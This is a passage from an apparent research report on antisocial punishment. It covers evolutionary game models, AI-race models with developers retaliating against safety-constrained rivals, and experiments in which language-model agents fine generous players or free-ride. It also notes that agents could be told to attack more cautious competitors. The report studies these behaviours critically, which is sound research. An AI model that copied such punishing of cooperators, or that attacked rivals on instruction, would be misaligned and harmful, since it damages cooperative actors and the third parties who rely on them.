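The model implies that many people who give little in a compulsory game would rather not play, and that these people do much of the antisocial punishing. Rand and Nowak tested both predictions in 2010 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments.

In the first experiment, 73 people received 40 cents each and chose between playing a public goods game in groups of four, with contributions doubled, and opting out for a fixed 50 cents. Each player would end with 80 cents if everyone contributed everything, and with 40 if nobody contributed. 32% opted out. All 73 then played the same game with new partners and no way to opt out. Those who had opted out contributed about 20 of their 40 cents, compared with about 30 for the others. Another 51 people played only the compulsory game and contributed about as much as the first group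 had on average, so playing the optional game first does not seem to have affected the result.

The second experiment had 196 participants, a quarter of whom opted out of the first game. This time, players in the compulsory game could also pay 4 cents to take 12 from another player, or 8 to take 24. They decided in advance what to do to someone who contributed 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 cents. When deciding whether to punish someone who gave at least as much as they did, people who had opted out spent an average of about 2.4 cents per decision, compared with about 1.2 cents for the others. Those who had opted out also spent more punishing people who gave everything, even after Rand and Nowak controlled for the punishers' own contributions.

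Both predictions held, but they support the model less than they seem to. In the model, the most common type of loner punishes cooperators but not defectors. The people who opted out, however, punished low contributors as much as everyone else did, which looks more like a general readiness to punish. Only about 50 people opted out in the second experiment, and the sums were tiny. In later experiments with a more diverse group, those who opted out did not punish cooperators to any significant extent, and most of the antisocial punishment came from low contributors.

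### When harming a rival pays

In these models, defectors benefit from punishing cooperators because it stops cooperators from spreading. They can also benefit directly if they care about how they do compared with their rivals.

Suppose that *N* rivals each compare themselves with the average of the others, and one of them pays γ to take β from another. The punisher's payoff falls by γ. The average of the others falls by β/(*N* − 1), because only one of them has lost anything. The punisher's standing therefore improves when

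β/(*N* − 1) > γ.

Punishers usually pay 1 to take 3 from a target. At that ratio, the condition holds in groups of two or three, the punisher only matches the others' average in groups of four, and the condition fails in larger groups. If three players have 100 each and one punishes another, the punisher has 99 and the other two average 98.5. In a group of four the others average 99, and in a group of five they average 99.25. The players in the 16 cities were in groups of four, so a fine left the punisher's standing relative to the group unchanged, although the punisher still gained on the target.

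Whether punishment benefits the punisher depends on what counts as winning. In the example with three rivals, the one who neither punished nor was fined still has 100 and is now in front. If only first place brings a reward, the punisher has reduced its own total and helped a competitor.

In a large group, rivals can still gain by punishing together. If *m* of them each fine the same target, each punisher gains relative to the average of the others when *m*β exceeds (*N* − *m*)γ. When β is three times γ, more than a quarter of the group must take part. Each punisher would do better still by letting the others punish, and *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017) examines this second-order free-riding.

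The condition is the same whether the target is a cooperator or a defector, so rivalry alone gives no reason to single out cooperators and may even be a reason to spare them. If a contributor in the four-player, 16-city game responds to a fine by giving ten fewer tokens, that reduction leaves the contributor 6 tokens better off and each other player 4 worse off. The punisher therefore loses about 3.3 tokens relative to the average of the others. Similarly, an AI developer that drops its safety limits under attack becomes a faster competitor. Rivalry therefore explains attacks that make a constrained developer lose money or customers better than it explains attempts to make the developer give up its limits.

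### Who can punish

The collapse of cooperation in Rand and Nowak's model depends heavily on what loners can do. García and Traulsen's *Leaving the loners alone* (2012) proposed that only players who take part in the game should be able to punish. According to Hauser, Nowak and Rand's *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics*, selection then favours cooperation again, even though defectors can still punish cooperators.

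The cycle suggests why. Loners have no defence against cooperators if they can't punish, and defectors have no defence against loners if they can't punish loners. That leaves cooperators who punish defectors as the only players who can defend themselves against those who would normally replace them. In politics and business, however, people can usually attack an effort they have no part in. For example, an investor that doesn't own an AI company can still pay for a campaign against a safety law.

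Hauser and colleagues also found that punishment fails to promote cooperation if players experiment often. Frequent random changes keep every strategy in the population, including unsuccessful ones. If everyone can punish, cooperators and defectors meet equal numbers of players who punish them, so the effects cancel out. If loners can neither punish nor be punished, they avoid the losses that cooperators and defectors inflict on each other, and cooperation becomes less common than it would be without punishment.

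This cancelling out depends partly on how the researchers listed the strategies. When every combination is listed once, newcomers are as likely to punish cooperators as to punish defectors. Students in most of the 16 cities punished low contributors more readily than high ones, so real people may not try both kinds of punishment equally often.

### Neighbours and groups

Cooperation often does better in models where players interact mainly with a few others, because cooperators who live near one another share the benefits. Rand and colleagues (2010) placed players on a lattice, a grid on which each player interacts only with neighbours. According to Hauser and colleagues, antisocial punishment prevented cooperative newcomers from invading a population of defectors when payoffs determined which players survived.

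Rand and Nowak argued that selection between groups would always work against antisocial punishment, since groups of cooperators who don't punish each other are better off. In *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations*, Powers, Taylor and Bryson (2012) tested that argument with a model that had no loners. Players form random groups, share a public good and punish one another. They then reproduce according to their payoffs and mix again before forming new groups. Groups with more cooperators grow larger, so cooperators can become more common overall even as their share falls within every mixed group.

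Each cooperator bears a personal cost of 0.1 to produce a benefit of 0.9, which the group shares. In a group smaller than nine, the cooperator's own share exceeds that cost. The table shows the group sizes in which cooperation evolved when players mixed every generation.

| Who could punish | Cooperation evolved in groups of |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Fewer than 9 |
| Only cooperators | Fewer than 14 |
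| Only defectors | Fewer than 7 |
| Both | Fewer than 9 |

Prosocial and antisocial punishment cancelled out here too, and group size alone determined the outcome. That result depends on starting with equal numbers of all four strategies, because both kinds of punishment work better when they are already common. With many punishers, each gives up less of its own payoff because it has fewer targets, and each target loses more.

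Powers and colleagues derive how common cooperators who never punish must be to gain ground on antisocial punishers. Their share of the population must exceed

(*Cn* − *B*)/((*n* − 1)(*P* + *K*)) + *P*/(*P* + *K*),

where *n* is the group size, *B* the benefit, *C* the cost of cooperating, *P* the loss from being punished and *K* the cost of punishing. With the values they used (*P* = 0.5 and *K* = 0.1), the threshold in groups of five is two thirds. Without punishment, cooperators in groups that small would spread from any starting point. As groups get very large, the threshold approaches 100%, so cooperators who don't punish can hardly ever displace defectors who do.

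When groups stayed together for several generations before mixing, the two kinds of punishment no longer cancelled each other out. If only cooperators could punish, longer-lasting groups allowed cooperation to survive at larger group sizes, because groups that had rid themselves of defectors had time to outgrow the others. Antisocial punishment removed much of this advantage. By the model's formulas, prosocial punishers in a large population need a share of more than a third to gain on defectors who don't punish, but about 58% to gain on defectors who do, and fewer groups start out above 58%. The effect depended on how severe the penalties were. With penalties below 0.4, adding antisocial punishment did not change the group sizes in which cooperation evolved.

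The antisocial punishers did not flourish when all 500 individuals formed a single group. Cooperation died out, leaving defectors, about 40% of whom punished. That share should have been about half if punishing had not lowered their payoffs. They were punishing the few cooperators that mutation kept reintroducing, who would have failed anyway.

All of these models treat punishment as all-or-nothing. *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* points out that a player who never punishes can therefore become a full antisocial punisher in a single step. If players moved towards punishing in small steps, a population that began with strong prosocial punishment might never reach antisocial punishment, though nobody had tested this when the paper appeared. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, let players coordinate their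 punishment while still allowing every strategy. Coordinated punishment of free riders could then emerge without anyone imposing it, but antisocial and opportunistic players limited its stability, partly because they could coordinate too.

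## How retaliation changes when cooperators cannot be driven out

Antisocial punishers often do well in evolutionary models because, like Rand and Nowak's loners, they have nobody to punish. If cooperators persist at a stable share of the population despite their losses, anyone committed to punishing them has to keep giving up payoff to do it, while defectors who leave the punishing to others give up nothing.

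### Defectors who leave the punishing to others

Szolnoki and Perc studied this kind of free-riding in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*. Their model has four strategies, and every player must take part in the game. Plain cooperators contribute 1 to the pool, and plain defectors contribute nothing. Punishing cooperators contribute and also fine every defector in their group. Punishing defectors contribute nothing and fine every cooperator.

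The players occupy a square grid. Each forms a group of five with the four players next to them and also belongs to the groups centred on those four. From time to time, a player compares earnings with a random neighbour and is more likely to copy the neighbour's strategy if the neighbour earned more. A player loses β in a group where all four others punish them, and loses γ in a group where they punish all four others. Both losses shrink in proportion when there are fewer punishers or targets. β and γ are the same for cooperators and defectors, so neither form of punishment has a built-in advantage.

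The table shows the payoffs in a group of two punishing cooperators, two plain defectors and one punishing defector. Contributions triple in value, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.36, as in one of Szolnoki and Perc's simulations.

| | Share of pool | Contribution | Fines received | Cost of punishing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing cooperator | 1.2 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Plain defector | 1.2 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.80 |
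| Punishing defector | 1.2 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.18 | 0.62 |

The punishing defector earns 0.18 less than the plain defectors, the exact amount it spent on fining cooperators. Second-order free-riding, which usually undermines people who punish free riders, here undermines those who punish contributors. The punishing cooperators do worst in this mixed group, but each would earn 2 in a group of only punishing cooperators, so they do better in compact clusters.

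Clustering is not enough to protect cooperators from punishing defectors. When contributions triple and those are the only two strategies, cooperation dies out at every level of fines and costs. Adding plain defectors can save it. Near a cluster of cooperators, plain defectors earn more than punishing ones and replace them, forming a thin belt around the cluster. The cooperators expand into the belt, whose members pay fines and don't retaliate, while the belt expands outwards into the punishing defectors' territory. Once the punishing defectors are gone, the cooperators take over the belt too.

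In one simulation, on a grid of 800 by 800 players, cooperators almost disappeared at first, but a small cluster of punishing cooperators happened to survive among plain defectors and eventually filled the whole grid. In another, Szolnoki and Perc placed two clusters of punishing cooperators, one large and one small, in a population of punishing defectors. The small cluster, which was surrounded by a belt of plain defectors, grew until it took over, while the large one, which had no belt, shrank.

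Cooperators can benefit when punishment has a high cost, because that cost puts punishing defectors at a disadvantage to plain ones. If the cost is low, punishing defectors can survive or even win. For some parameter values, the strategies cycle indefinitely, with punishing defectors replacing punishing cooperators, who replace plain defectors, who replace punishing defectors wherever cooperators are nearby. But if punishing costs too much relative to the fines, cooperators die out. Plain and punishing defectors then earn the same, so which of them spreads depends only on chance.

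Szolnoki and Perc also tried multiplying contributions by 3.8, which is enough for clustered cooperators to survive without any punishment. Defectors who punished then survived only in a tiny range of fines and costs.

These results were unexpected. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017), which Szolnoki co-authored, had just reviewed the earlier models and concluded that antisocial punishment makes sanctions ineffective. Szolnoki and Perc think some earlier lattice simulations were misleading because the grids were so small that a promising cluster could die out by chance.

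The escape also requires players to have a few stable partners. If they meet at random, cooperators die out unless the multiplier exceeds the group size, which here is five. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and most of them compete with all the others. A new law or an advertising campaign can also affect them all at once, so a protective belt is hard to imagine. The undercutting is easier to imagine, since a company that lets its rivals pay for an attack on a safety rule saves money and still shares in the result. But the belt protects only cooperators who punish. With a multiplier of three, cooperators who don't punish die out, so a developer that restrains only itself gains nothing from the belt.

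### Retaliators who discipline their allies

Undercutting works only if plain defectors aren't punished for it. *The evolution of punishing institutions* (Salahshour, 2020) models a population in which they are. Cooperators can pay into a fund that punishes defectors, and defectors can pay into one that punishes cooperators. Each fund also spends a fixed fraction of its money fining members of its own side who didn't pay in.

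If that fraction is small, punishment of either kind fails to evolve, for the familiar reason that non-payers do better. With a larger fraction, both funds can sustain themselves even though players meet at random. Starting from equal numbers of all four strategies, punishing defectors take over if punishment is effective and the public good yields little. Punishing cooperators take over if both yield a lot. (If a fund spends nearly everything on its own non-payers, punishment fails again.)

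The outcome also depends on the starting mix of strategies. Salahshour used groups of nine, and whenever the multiplier is below nine, a population of plain defectors, punishing defectors or punishing cooperators can be stable. An industry association that could make reluctant members pay for its campaigns would resemble the defectors' fund, and its retaliation might not fade even if some companies would rather save the money.

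### Reputation in a game that players can leave

Cooperators can also persist because others know who they are. In *Reputation and punishment sustain cooperation in the optional public goods game*, Podder, Righi and Pancotto (2021) simulated 1,000 players who could contribute, defect or stay out, and who could punish anyone. The players met in random groups of five that lasted eleven rounds on average. The game tripled contributions and paid 1 to anyone who stayed out. Punishing someone took 1 from the punisher and 2 from the target.

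Each player's latest action determined their reputation. Cooperators always scored 1, and the researchers compared four norms for scoring defectors and loners. The "anti-defector" norm gave defectors −1 and loners 0, the "anti-loner" norm did the reverse, and the other two treated defectors and loners alike. Players could base their choice on the average reputation of the others in their group, for example by cooperating if it was above 0 and staying out otherwise. Together with every combination of whom to punish, these options gave 88 strategies.

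Without reputation or punishment, players cooperated about 20% of the time. The anti-defector norm alone raised this to about 40%, but punishment alone did not increase it. With both, cooperation rose further and became the most common choice, and antisocial punishment almost disappeared. Within each of the five leading strategies, at least three quarters of players punished nobody, and nearly all the others punished only defectors or loners.

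Defectors lose heavily by punishing cooperators when cooperators are common. If a contribution costs 1, a defector in a group with four cooperators earns 2.4, but fining all four reduces this to −1.6, which is worse than staying out. Antisocial punishment also failed to keep conditional cooperators from spreading, probably because they can avoid it among loners. The average reputation among loners is 0, so a player who cooperates only when the average is higher also stays out. Loners who fine only cooperators have no reason to fine this player, who can wait for a group with a higher average reputation.

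Under the anti-loner norm, however, cooperation collapsed and loners dominated even when punishment was available. If that applies to AI, a developer that declines to build a risky system must not end up with a worse reputation than one that builds it carelessly.

Podder and colleagues also assume that everyone knows everyone else's true reputation. In politics, opponents of a safety rule can spend money persuading people that its supporters are cynical or foolish, which the model leaves out. Cooperation in the model also still depended partly on punishment. Players often switched strategy at random, which kept reintroducing people who punished defectors, and cooperation was lower when such switches were rarer.

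### AI race models leave retaliation out

Some models of races between AI developers include sanctions. *To regulate or not* (2019) introduced the basic version, in which developers who skip safety precautions move faster but risk losing everything in a disaster. Its only sanction is a chance that someone catches an unsafe developer.

Suppose that skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and leads to a disaster with probability *p*. If the prize for winning is very large, developers as a group gain from skipping precautions only when 1.5(1 − *p*) > 1, or *p* is below a third. But an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. With equal numbers of both, unsafe developers win three times as much of the prize on average, so they do better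 whenever 3 × 1.5(1 − *p*) > 1, or *p* is below about 78%. When *p* is between a third and 78%, unsafe development spreads even though the group would be better off if everyone were careful.

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* adds a safe developer that can give up some of its own speed to slow an unsafe rival. This reduces unsafe development in the middle range, sometimes even when the punisher loses as much speed as the target, but at low risk it can discourage development that would have benefited the group. The paper notes that developers might also slow competitors for "nefarious" reasons, for instance with cyber-attacks, but it models only interventions by safe players against unsafe ones.

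*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers who can promise each other to take precautions. Those who keep the promise, or an outside institution, can punish those who break it. Developers who openly refuse to promise can be unsafe without being punished, and they never punish anyone.

In other work in this line, developers can only choose to be safe or unsafe. Examples are *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which language models play the race. Fernández Domingos and Han include a strategy called "Conditionally Antisocial Safe", but it only starts with an unsafe move and then responds to the opponent's last move. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) is a review that covers models of AI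 development and regulation. Its questions for future research concern users' trust, public scandals and the design of regulation.

In none of these models, therefore, can an unsafe developer punish a safe one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a closer case, in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, but they are responding to a rival's progress, not its caution.

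The omission may not matter much in the simplest races, where an unsafe developer already beats a safe one. With the values in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments*, and ignoring disasters, an unsafe developer earns about 152 per round against a safe rival. If it gave up 0.3 of its speed to stop that rival completely, it would gain the rest of the market but take longer to reach the prize, and would earn only about 124. But if the safe developer can punish, it can give up 0.3 of its own speed to slow the unsafe one by 1. The safe developer's speed is then 0.7 and the unsafe one's is 0.5, so the safe developer wins. The unsafe developer therefore has a reason to attack first.

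### An illustrative model

The model below is original to this report, and its numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The population has three types of actor: constrained actors (share *x*), plain unconstrained actors who punish nobody (share *y*), and retaliators, who are unconstrained and attack constrained actors (share *z*).

| Type | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Constrained | *s*(1 − *x*) − *t* − β*z* |
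| Plain unconstrained | 0 |
| Retaliator | (*r* − γ)*x* |

Constrained actors earn a trust premium because some customers and partners prefer to deal with them. The premium is close to *s* when constrained actors are rare and shrinks as they become common, since caution then no longer sets them apart. They also lose *t* to the alignment tax and β*z* to retaliation. Retaliators lose γ*x* by attacking and gain *rx*, where *r* is the private return to retaliation, such as a contract that would otherwise have gone to the target. These payoffs omit the public benefit of restraint because everyone receives it equally.

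A strategy becomes more common when it earns more than the population average and less common when it earns less. Selection is frequency-dependent, meaning that a strategy's success depends on how common it and its rivals are.

Let *s* = 0.5 and *t* = 0.2. Without retaliators, constrained actors gain on plain ones as long as the premium, 0.5(1 − *x*), exceeds the tax of 0.2, so their share of the population, *x*, settles at 60%.

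Suppose retaliation brings no private return (*r* = 0) and does a lot of harm (β = 1). Retaliators earn −γ*x*, so they do worse than plain rivals whenever there are any constrained actors. If a few retaliators appear in the settled population, they temporarily reduce the constrained share, but their numbers then fall and the share recovers to 60%.

The starting mix decides the outcome, as in Salahshour's model, so the result is different if retaliators are common before constrained actors have established themselves. A rare constrained actor earns about 0.5 − 0.2 − *z*, which is negative if retaliators make up more than 30% of the population. With 40% retaliators, a newcomer that accepts safety limits earns about −0.1 and soon gives up. Retaliators then have almost nobody to attack, so being ready to attack doesn't reduce what they earn, and plain rivals have no advantage over them.

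The result changes when retaliators gain from retaliating. Let *r* − γ = 0.1 and β = 0.2. In the settled population, a newly arrived retaliator earns 0.06 while plain rivals earn 0, so retaliators spread and replace them. Once only constrained actors and retaliators remain, constrained actors earn 0.1 − 0.3*x* and retaliators earn 0.1*x*. These payoffs are equal at *x* = 0.25, so the population settles at 25% constrained actors and 75% retaliators, each earning 0.025.

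Retaliators who profit from constrained actors need some of them to survive, though. If the net return stays at 0.1 and the harm, β, varies, the share of constrained actors settles at (0.3 − β)/(0.6 − β).

| Harm β | Constrained actors | Payoff of each retaliator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 40% | 0.040 |
| 0.20 | 25% | 0.025 |
| 0.25 | 14% | 0.014 |
| 0.30 or more | 0% | 0 |

The harshest retaliators destroy their own source of income. They would earn more if they all held back, but each has little reason to do so alone.

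### Two opposite predictions

When targets survive, the model predicts that retaliation will gradually decline if it only leaves the retaliator worse off, because retaliating against each surviving target brings further losses that rivals who don't retaliate avoid. If retaliation benefits the retaliator, the model predicts that it will continue, because each surviving target remains an opportunity to gain.

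Whether retaliation spreads depends on who receives the gain. If a campaign against a safety rule succeeds and every unconstrained company benefits equally, the ones that paid for the campaign are still worse off than the ones that didn't, so other companies have no reason to copy them. But a company that wins a rival's contract by attacking it keeps the money, and others may try the same.

If retaliation uses up the retaliators' resources and gains them nothing, it should lose supporters over time, with companies that once paid for attacks leaving them to others. If retaliators benefit, retaliation should attract newcomers and increase when there are more constrained actors to attack. Cases in which targets survived can provide some evidence of which prediction is right, but a few months of quiet could mean that the retaliators are waiting for the next election or contract.

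### Where the model could mislead

Constrained actors survive mainly because of the trust premium. If it never exceeds the alignment tax, they disappear even without retaliation. *Trust or Check?* (2026), which models how closely users decide to monitor developers, shows that good behaviour and trust can each occur without the other. In one of the model's three long-run outcomes, everyone uses unsafe AI. Safe AI becomes widespread only if penalties for unsafe behaviour exceed the extra cost of safety and checking is easy enough for users to do at least occasionally. Retaliators might also reduce the premium by damaging a target's reputation, which could harm the target more than a fixed loss would.

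The model tracks each strategy's share of a large population, so it is a poor description of an industry with a few leading companies. One bankruptcy or change of government could remove a strategy that persists in the model. Companies and governments also don't simply copy whoever did best last year, and a legislator who loses an election may have no chance to recover.

The model assumes that each retaliator does the same harm to every constrained actor, however many there are. A company with a fixed budget has to choose its targets, so if there were more constrained actors, each would face less harm on average and could persist more easily. Constrained actors might also defend one another or appeal to a court, which the model leaves out.

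Finally, the benefit of retaliation may not last. A company can win a particular contract or defeat a particular bill only once, so retaliation that benefits it at first can later use up resources for no gain. Conversely, a company that gains nothing from one attack may learn from it how to benefit from the next.

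## Language-model agents that punish high contributors

Researchers have also run public goods games in which every player is an AI agent. At each decision, a language model receives a prompt describing the game and replies with a number, such as how much to contribute or how heavily to fine another player. The agents' habits come from the model's training, whereas players in the evolutionary models copy whoever earned most. The agents may therefore punish in ways that never benefited anyone.

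### Fines in six sizes of one model

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran the game from the 16-city experiment with Qwen 2.5, a family of language models that Alibaba released in 2024. (A level-k player reasons a fixed number of steps about what others will do.) Using one family let Teo compare models that differ mainly in size, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

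Four agents, all copies of the same model, played by the same rules as the students. In the version with fines, each agent could assign up to ten punishment points to each of the others.

Teo measured whom the agents punished by calculating how much more punishment a player received for each additional token it contributed. A slope of 0.5 means that a player who contributed ten more tokens received five more units of punishment. The last column shows the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it imposed in the next.

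| Model size | Final contribution without fines | Final contribution with fines | Slope, all rounds | Slope, round 1 | Retaliation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5B | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3B | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7B | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14B | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 32B | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

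Over all ten rounds, high contributors received more punishment at three of the six sizes. The slope doesn't account for what the punisher gave, so it doesn't measure antisocial punishment exactly. But any fine on a group's highest contributor is antisocial by definition, because it comes from a player who gave the same or less.

The option to punish slightly lowered final contributions at every size, but it raised them by about 12 tokens in the human experiments Teo uses for comparison.

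### Why revenge does not explain the fines

Agents had no earlier fines to avenge in the first round, yet the slope was already 1.41 in the 1.5B model and 1.04 in the 14B model, both higher than over the whole game. In later rounds, the punishment an agent had received barely predicted how much it would impose next.

The low correlation in the second result doesn't show that these agents would forgive a fine if their prompts included it. Teo prints the prompts in an appendix, and none of them lists the fines an agent has received. The prompt for the punishment decision lists only the current round's contributions, and a language model has no access to earlier rounds unless the prompt includes them. The agents apparently had no information about earlier fines against them, so revenge can't explain the fines they imposed.

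Resentment between cooperators and free riders is also an unlikely explanation. The four players are copies of one model, so a high contributor is just a copy that happened to produce a larger number that round. Teo proposes that the agents react by reflex to whoever stands out most.

An even simpler explanation may be that a small model gives larger numbers to players with larger numbers next to them, since the prompt shows a number next to each player and asks for another in return. The model might also treat the task as awarding marks out of ten, and so be trying to reward the players it fined. Researchers could test the first idea by listing what each player kept instead of what each gave. If the agents are only matching large numbers with large numbers, the heaviest fines should then fall on free riders.

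### How much the unstable slope can support

Teo rightly treats the slope as a secondary observation that others need to replicate. The slope is close to zero in the 0.5B and 3B models and negative in the 32B model, which punished low contributors more. The draft gives no standard errors for the slopes, so it's hard to tell how much of this variation is due to chance.

The 7B model is a particular problem for the claim that the pattern appears in round 1. It had the second-highest slope over the whole game (0.54), but in the first round it punished low contributors more than high contributors (−0.54). The two values differ only in sign, which could be a coincidence or a mistake in the draft.

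Teo also changed the name of the fine while keeping its cost and effect the same. The slope moved substantially with the wording, but the draft tabulates only final contributions for each name, and only for four sizes:

| Model size | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 10.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| 7B | 13.6 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| 14B | 10.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
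| 32B | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

The harsher words did not consistently lower contributions. In the 14B model, replacing "punishment" with "points" reduced contributions by 4.8 tokens, more than twice the effect of introducing fines. With the word "fee", the 7B model contributed slightly more than it did without fines.

Some replies were unreadable, and Teo's software counted them as zero punishment. If these errors were random, they would have pulled the slopes towards zero without changing their direction, so the small slopes may partly reflect bad formatting.

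The experiment therefore shows that some models fine generous players without provocation when given certain prompts, but it does not establish that language models in general tend to do this. The largest model's results are evidence against such a tendency.

### Agents that can also reward

Teo's agents could fine another player or do nothing. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) also let agents reward one another. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and in each round every agent chose to join a group with sanctions or one without. Members of the sanctioning group received 20 extra tokens that they could keep or spend. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took three away.

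In the table, free-riding means contributing five or fewer of 20 tokens. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini are "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 0.05 |
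| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 0.60 |

Only reasoning models free-rode, and not all of them did so often. The figures for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini come from one run each. Every model rewarded more than it punished, while people in a similar experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. Agents that can only fine or do nothing may therefore punish more than they would if they could also reward.

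Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues don't break punishments down by how much the target had contributed, so their results don't show how often contributors were punished. They do follow one o1-mini agent that joined the sanctioning group in the first round and contributed 10 tokens, about as much as it later said others had been giving. Other members punished it heavily. It moved to the group without sanctions, contributed nothing in the next round and was still free-riding in round 10, explaining that this avoided penalties. This is only one agent, but it shows how punishing a contributor can produce a free rider.

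Unlike Teo's agents, these could see the punishment they had received, so revenge was possible in principle. But their labels changed every round, so they couldn't single out whoever had fined them. Many seem to have worried about retaliation anyway. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the reasons agents gave for their decisions. In the models whose cooperation increased over time, about 31% of explanations for punishing or rewarding mentioned avoiding retaliation or punishment. These explanations may not reflect what produced the decisions.

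### Did signalling cooperation attract punishment?

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, grouped four different open models in a ten-round game with fines and told each to maximise its own score. When the agents could send short messages first, contributions rose from 48% to 71% of their tokens, but average earnings fell from 184 tokens to 128. They attribute the drop to agents who signalled cooperation becoming targets for exploitation and punishment.

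If so, announcing restraint could be riskier than practising it quietly. Under the game's rules, ten rounds at those contribution levels would have earned each player about 258 tokens without messages and 285 with them, before fines. Fines must then have reduced each player's earnings by about 73 tokens without messages and 158 with them.

But another result in the paper raises doubts about this comparison. When contributions were multiplied by four, agents with messages contributed everything and earned 480 tokens each, which the paper describes as optimal. Without fines, full contribution should have earned each agent 800 tokens over ten rounds, or exactly 480 over six. If the groups with messages played fewer rounds, that alone could explain much of their lower earnings in the main comparison.

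More fines also wouldn't show that agents were fining cooperators. Madmoun and Lahlou quote one decision in which an agent fined the player who had contributed least.

### Agents told how to punish

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, wrote a punishment strategy into each agent's prompt. Eight agents based on Llama 3 met for meals in groups of four and split the bill. Ordering the cheap meal counted as cooperation and ordering the expensive one as defection. The four strategies were:

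- **Cooperator-punisher:** cooperates and punishes defectors.
- **Easy-going cooperator:** cooperates and never punishes.
- **Reluctant cooperator:** defects until punished, then cooperates.
- **Moralist:** cooperates and punishes both defectors and anyone who fails to punish when they should.

After each meal, agents tended to copy higher earners, as in the evolutionary models. Reluctant cooperators disappeared in the four simulations where the researchers made a fine take three or six times as much from its target as it cost the punisher. They took over when the researchers let the model choose the amounts. The researchers ran only six simulations, each only ten meals long.

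A moralist who fines an easy-going cooperator punishes someone who contributed just as much. This meets the definition of antisocial punishment, even though the aim is to enforce cooperation and none of the strategies punishes cooperation itself.

The agents followed their assigned strategies almost perfectly, which is evidence that they obey instructions but doesn't show what they would do without instructions. Their obedience could still matter in practice, because a company that wanted its agents to attack competitors more cautious than itself might only have to tell them to.

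### Newer experiments

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested eleven models, and in the median model agents bought punishment in 97% of runs. Nine models allowed a comparison with and without fines. In four of them, final contributions were lower with fines, by as much as 53% of an agent's tokens, and the drops were largest in the models that spent the most on punishment. Either fines on high contributors or indiscriminate fines could produce this result. Two models from Qwen 3, the successor to the family Teo used, never bought punishment, so Teo's results may not apply even to later versions of the same model.

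Agents also seem less inclined to punish when they design the rules. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed which rules their group should adopt, and in 30 runs they never proposed that members pay to punish one another. They preferred penalties that an overseer or the system itself would administer. An evolutionary search for good rules, by contrast, produced punishment between peers.

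*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tests more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, in a game where a group must reach a target to avoid the risk of a loss. Several models contributed almost the same amount whether or not the risk was high enough to make the target worthwhile. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing when there was no risk, but otherwise didn't adjust its contribution to the size of the risk. Agents this insensitive to the stakes might also keep contributing under retaliation, though the benchmark's results suggest that some models would contribute less.

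### Safety limits remain untested

A search in October 2026 found no experiment in which agents with real safety limits compete against agents without them and can pay to harm each other. Contributing tokens is a poor substitute for having such a limit, because an agent can contribute 5 tokens in one round and 15 in the next, whereas a developer may train a model to refuse certain tasks every time, however much it loses by refusing.

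A useful experiment would give agents paid work, some of which harms third parties. Safety-constrained agents would turn down the harmful tasks, and the other agents could then pay to reduce the constrained agents' earnings. To separate retaliation from ordinary rivalry, some groups would need an agent that earns just as little for reasons unrelated to safety. If the others attacked both kinds of agent equally, the safety limit would not be the reason.

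The agents would also need to know who had harmed them, or the experiment couldn't test for revenge. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes a public goods game with managers and elections in which researchers can adjust how transparent punishment is, so part of the method already exists.

A rule against harming others might also stop constrained agents from retaliating. The contest would then resemble evolutionary models in which only defectors can punish, and cooperation fares worse in those models than it does with no punishment at all. But a constrained agent that customers trust might earn enough to survive without retaliating, so an experiment that left out customers could exaggerate the danger.

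## The election spending against Alex Bores

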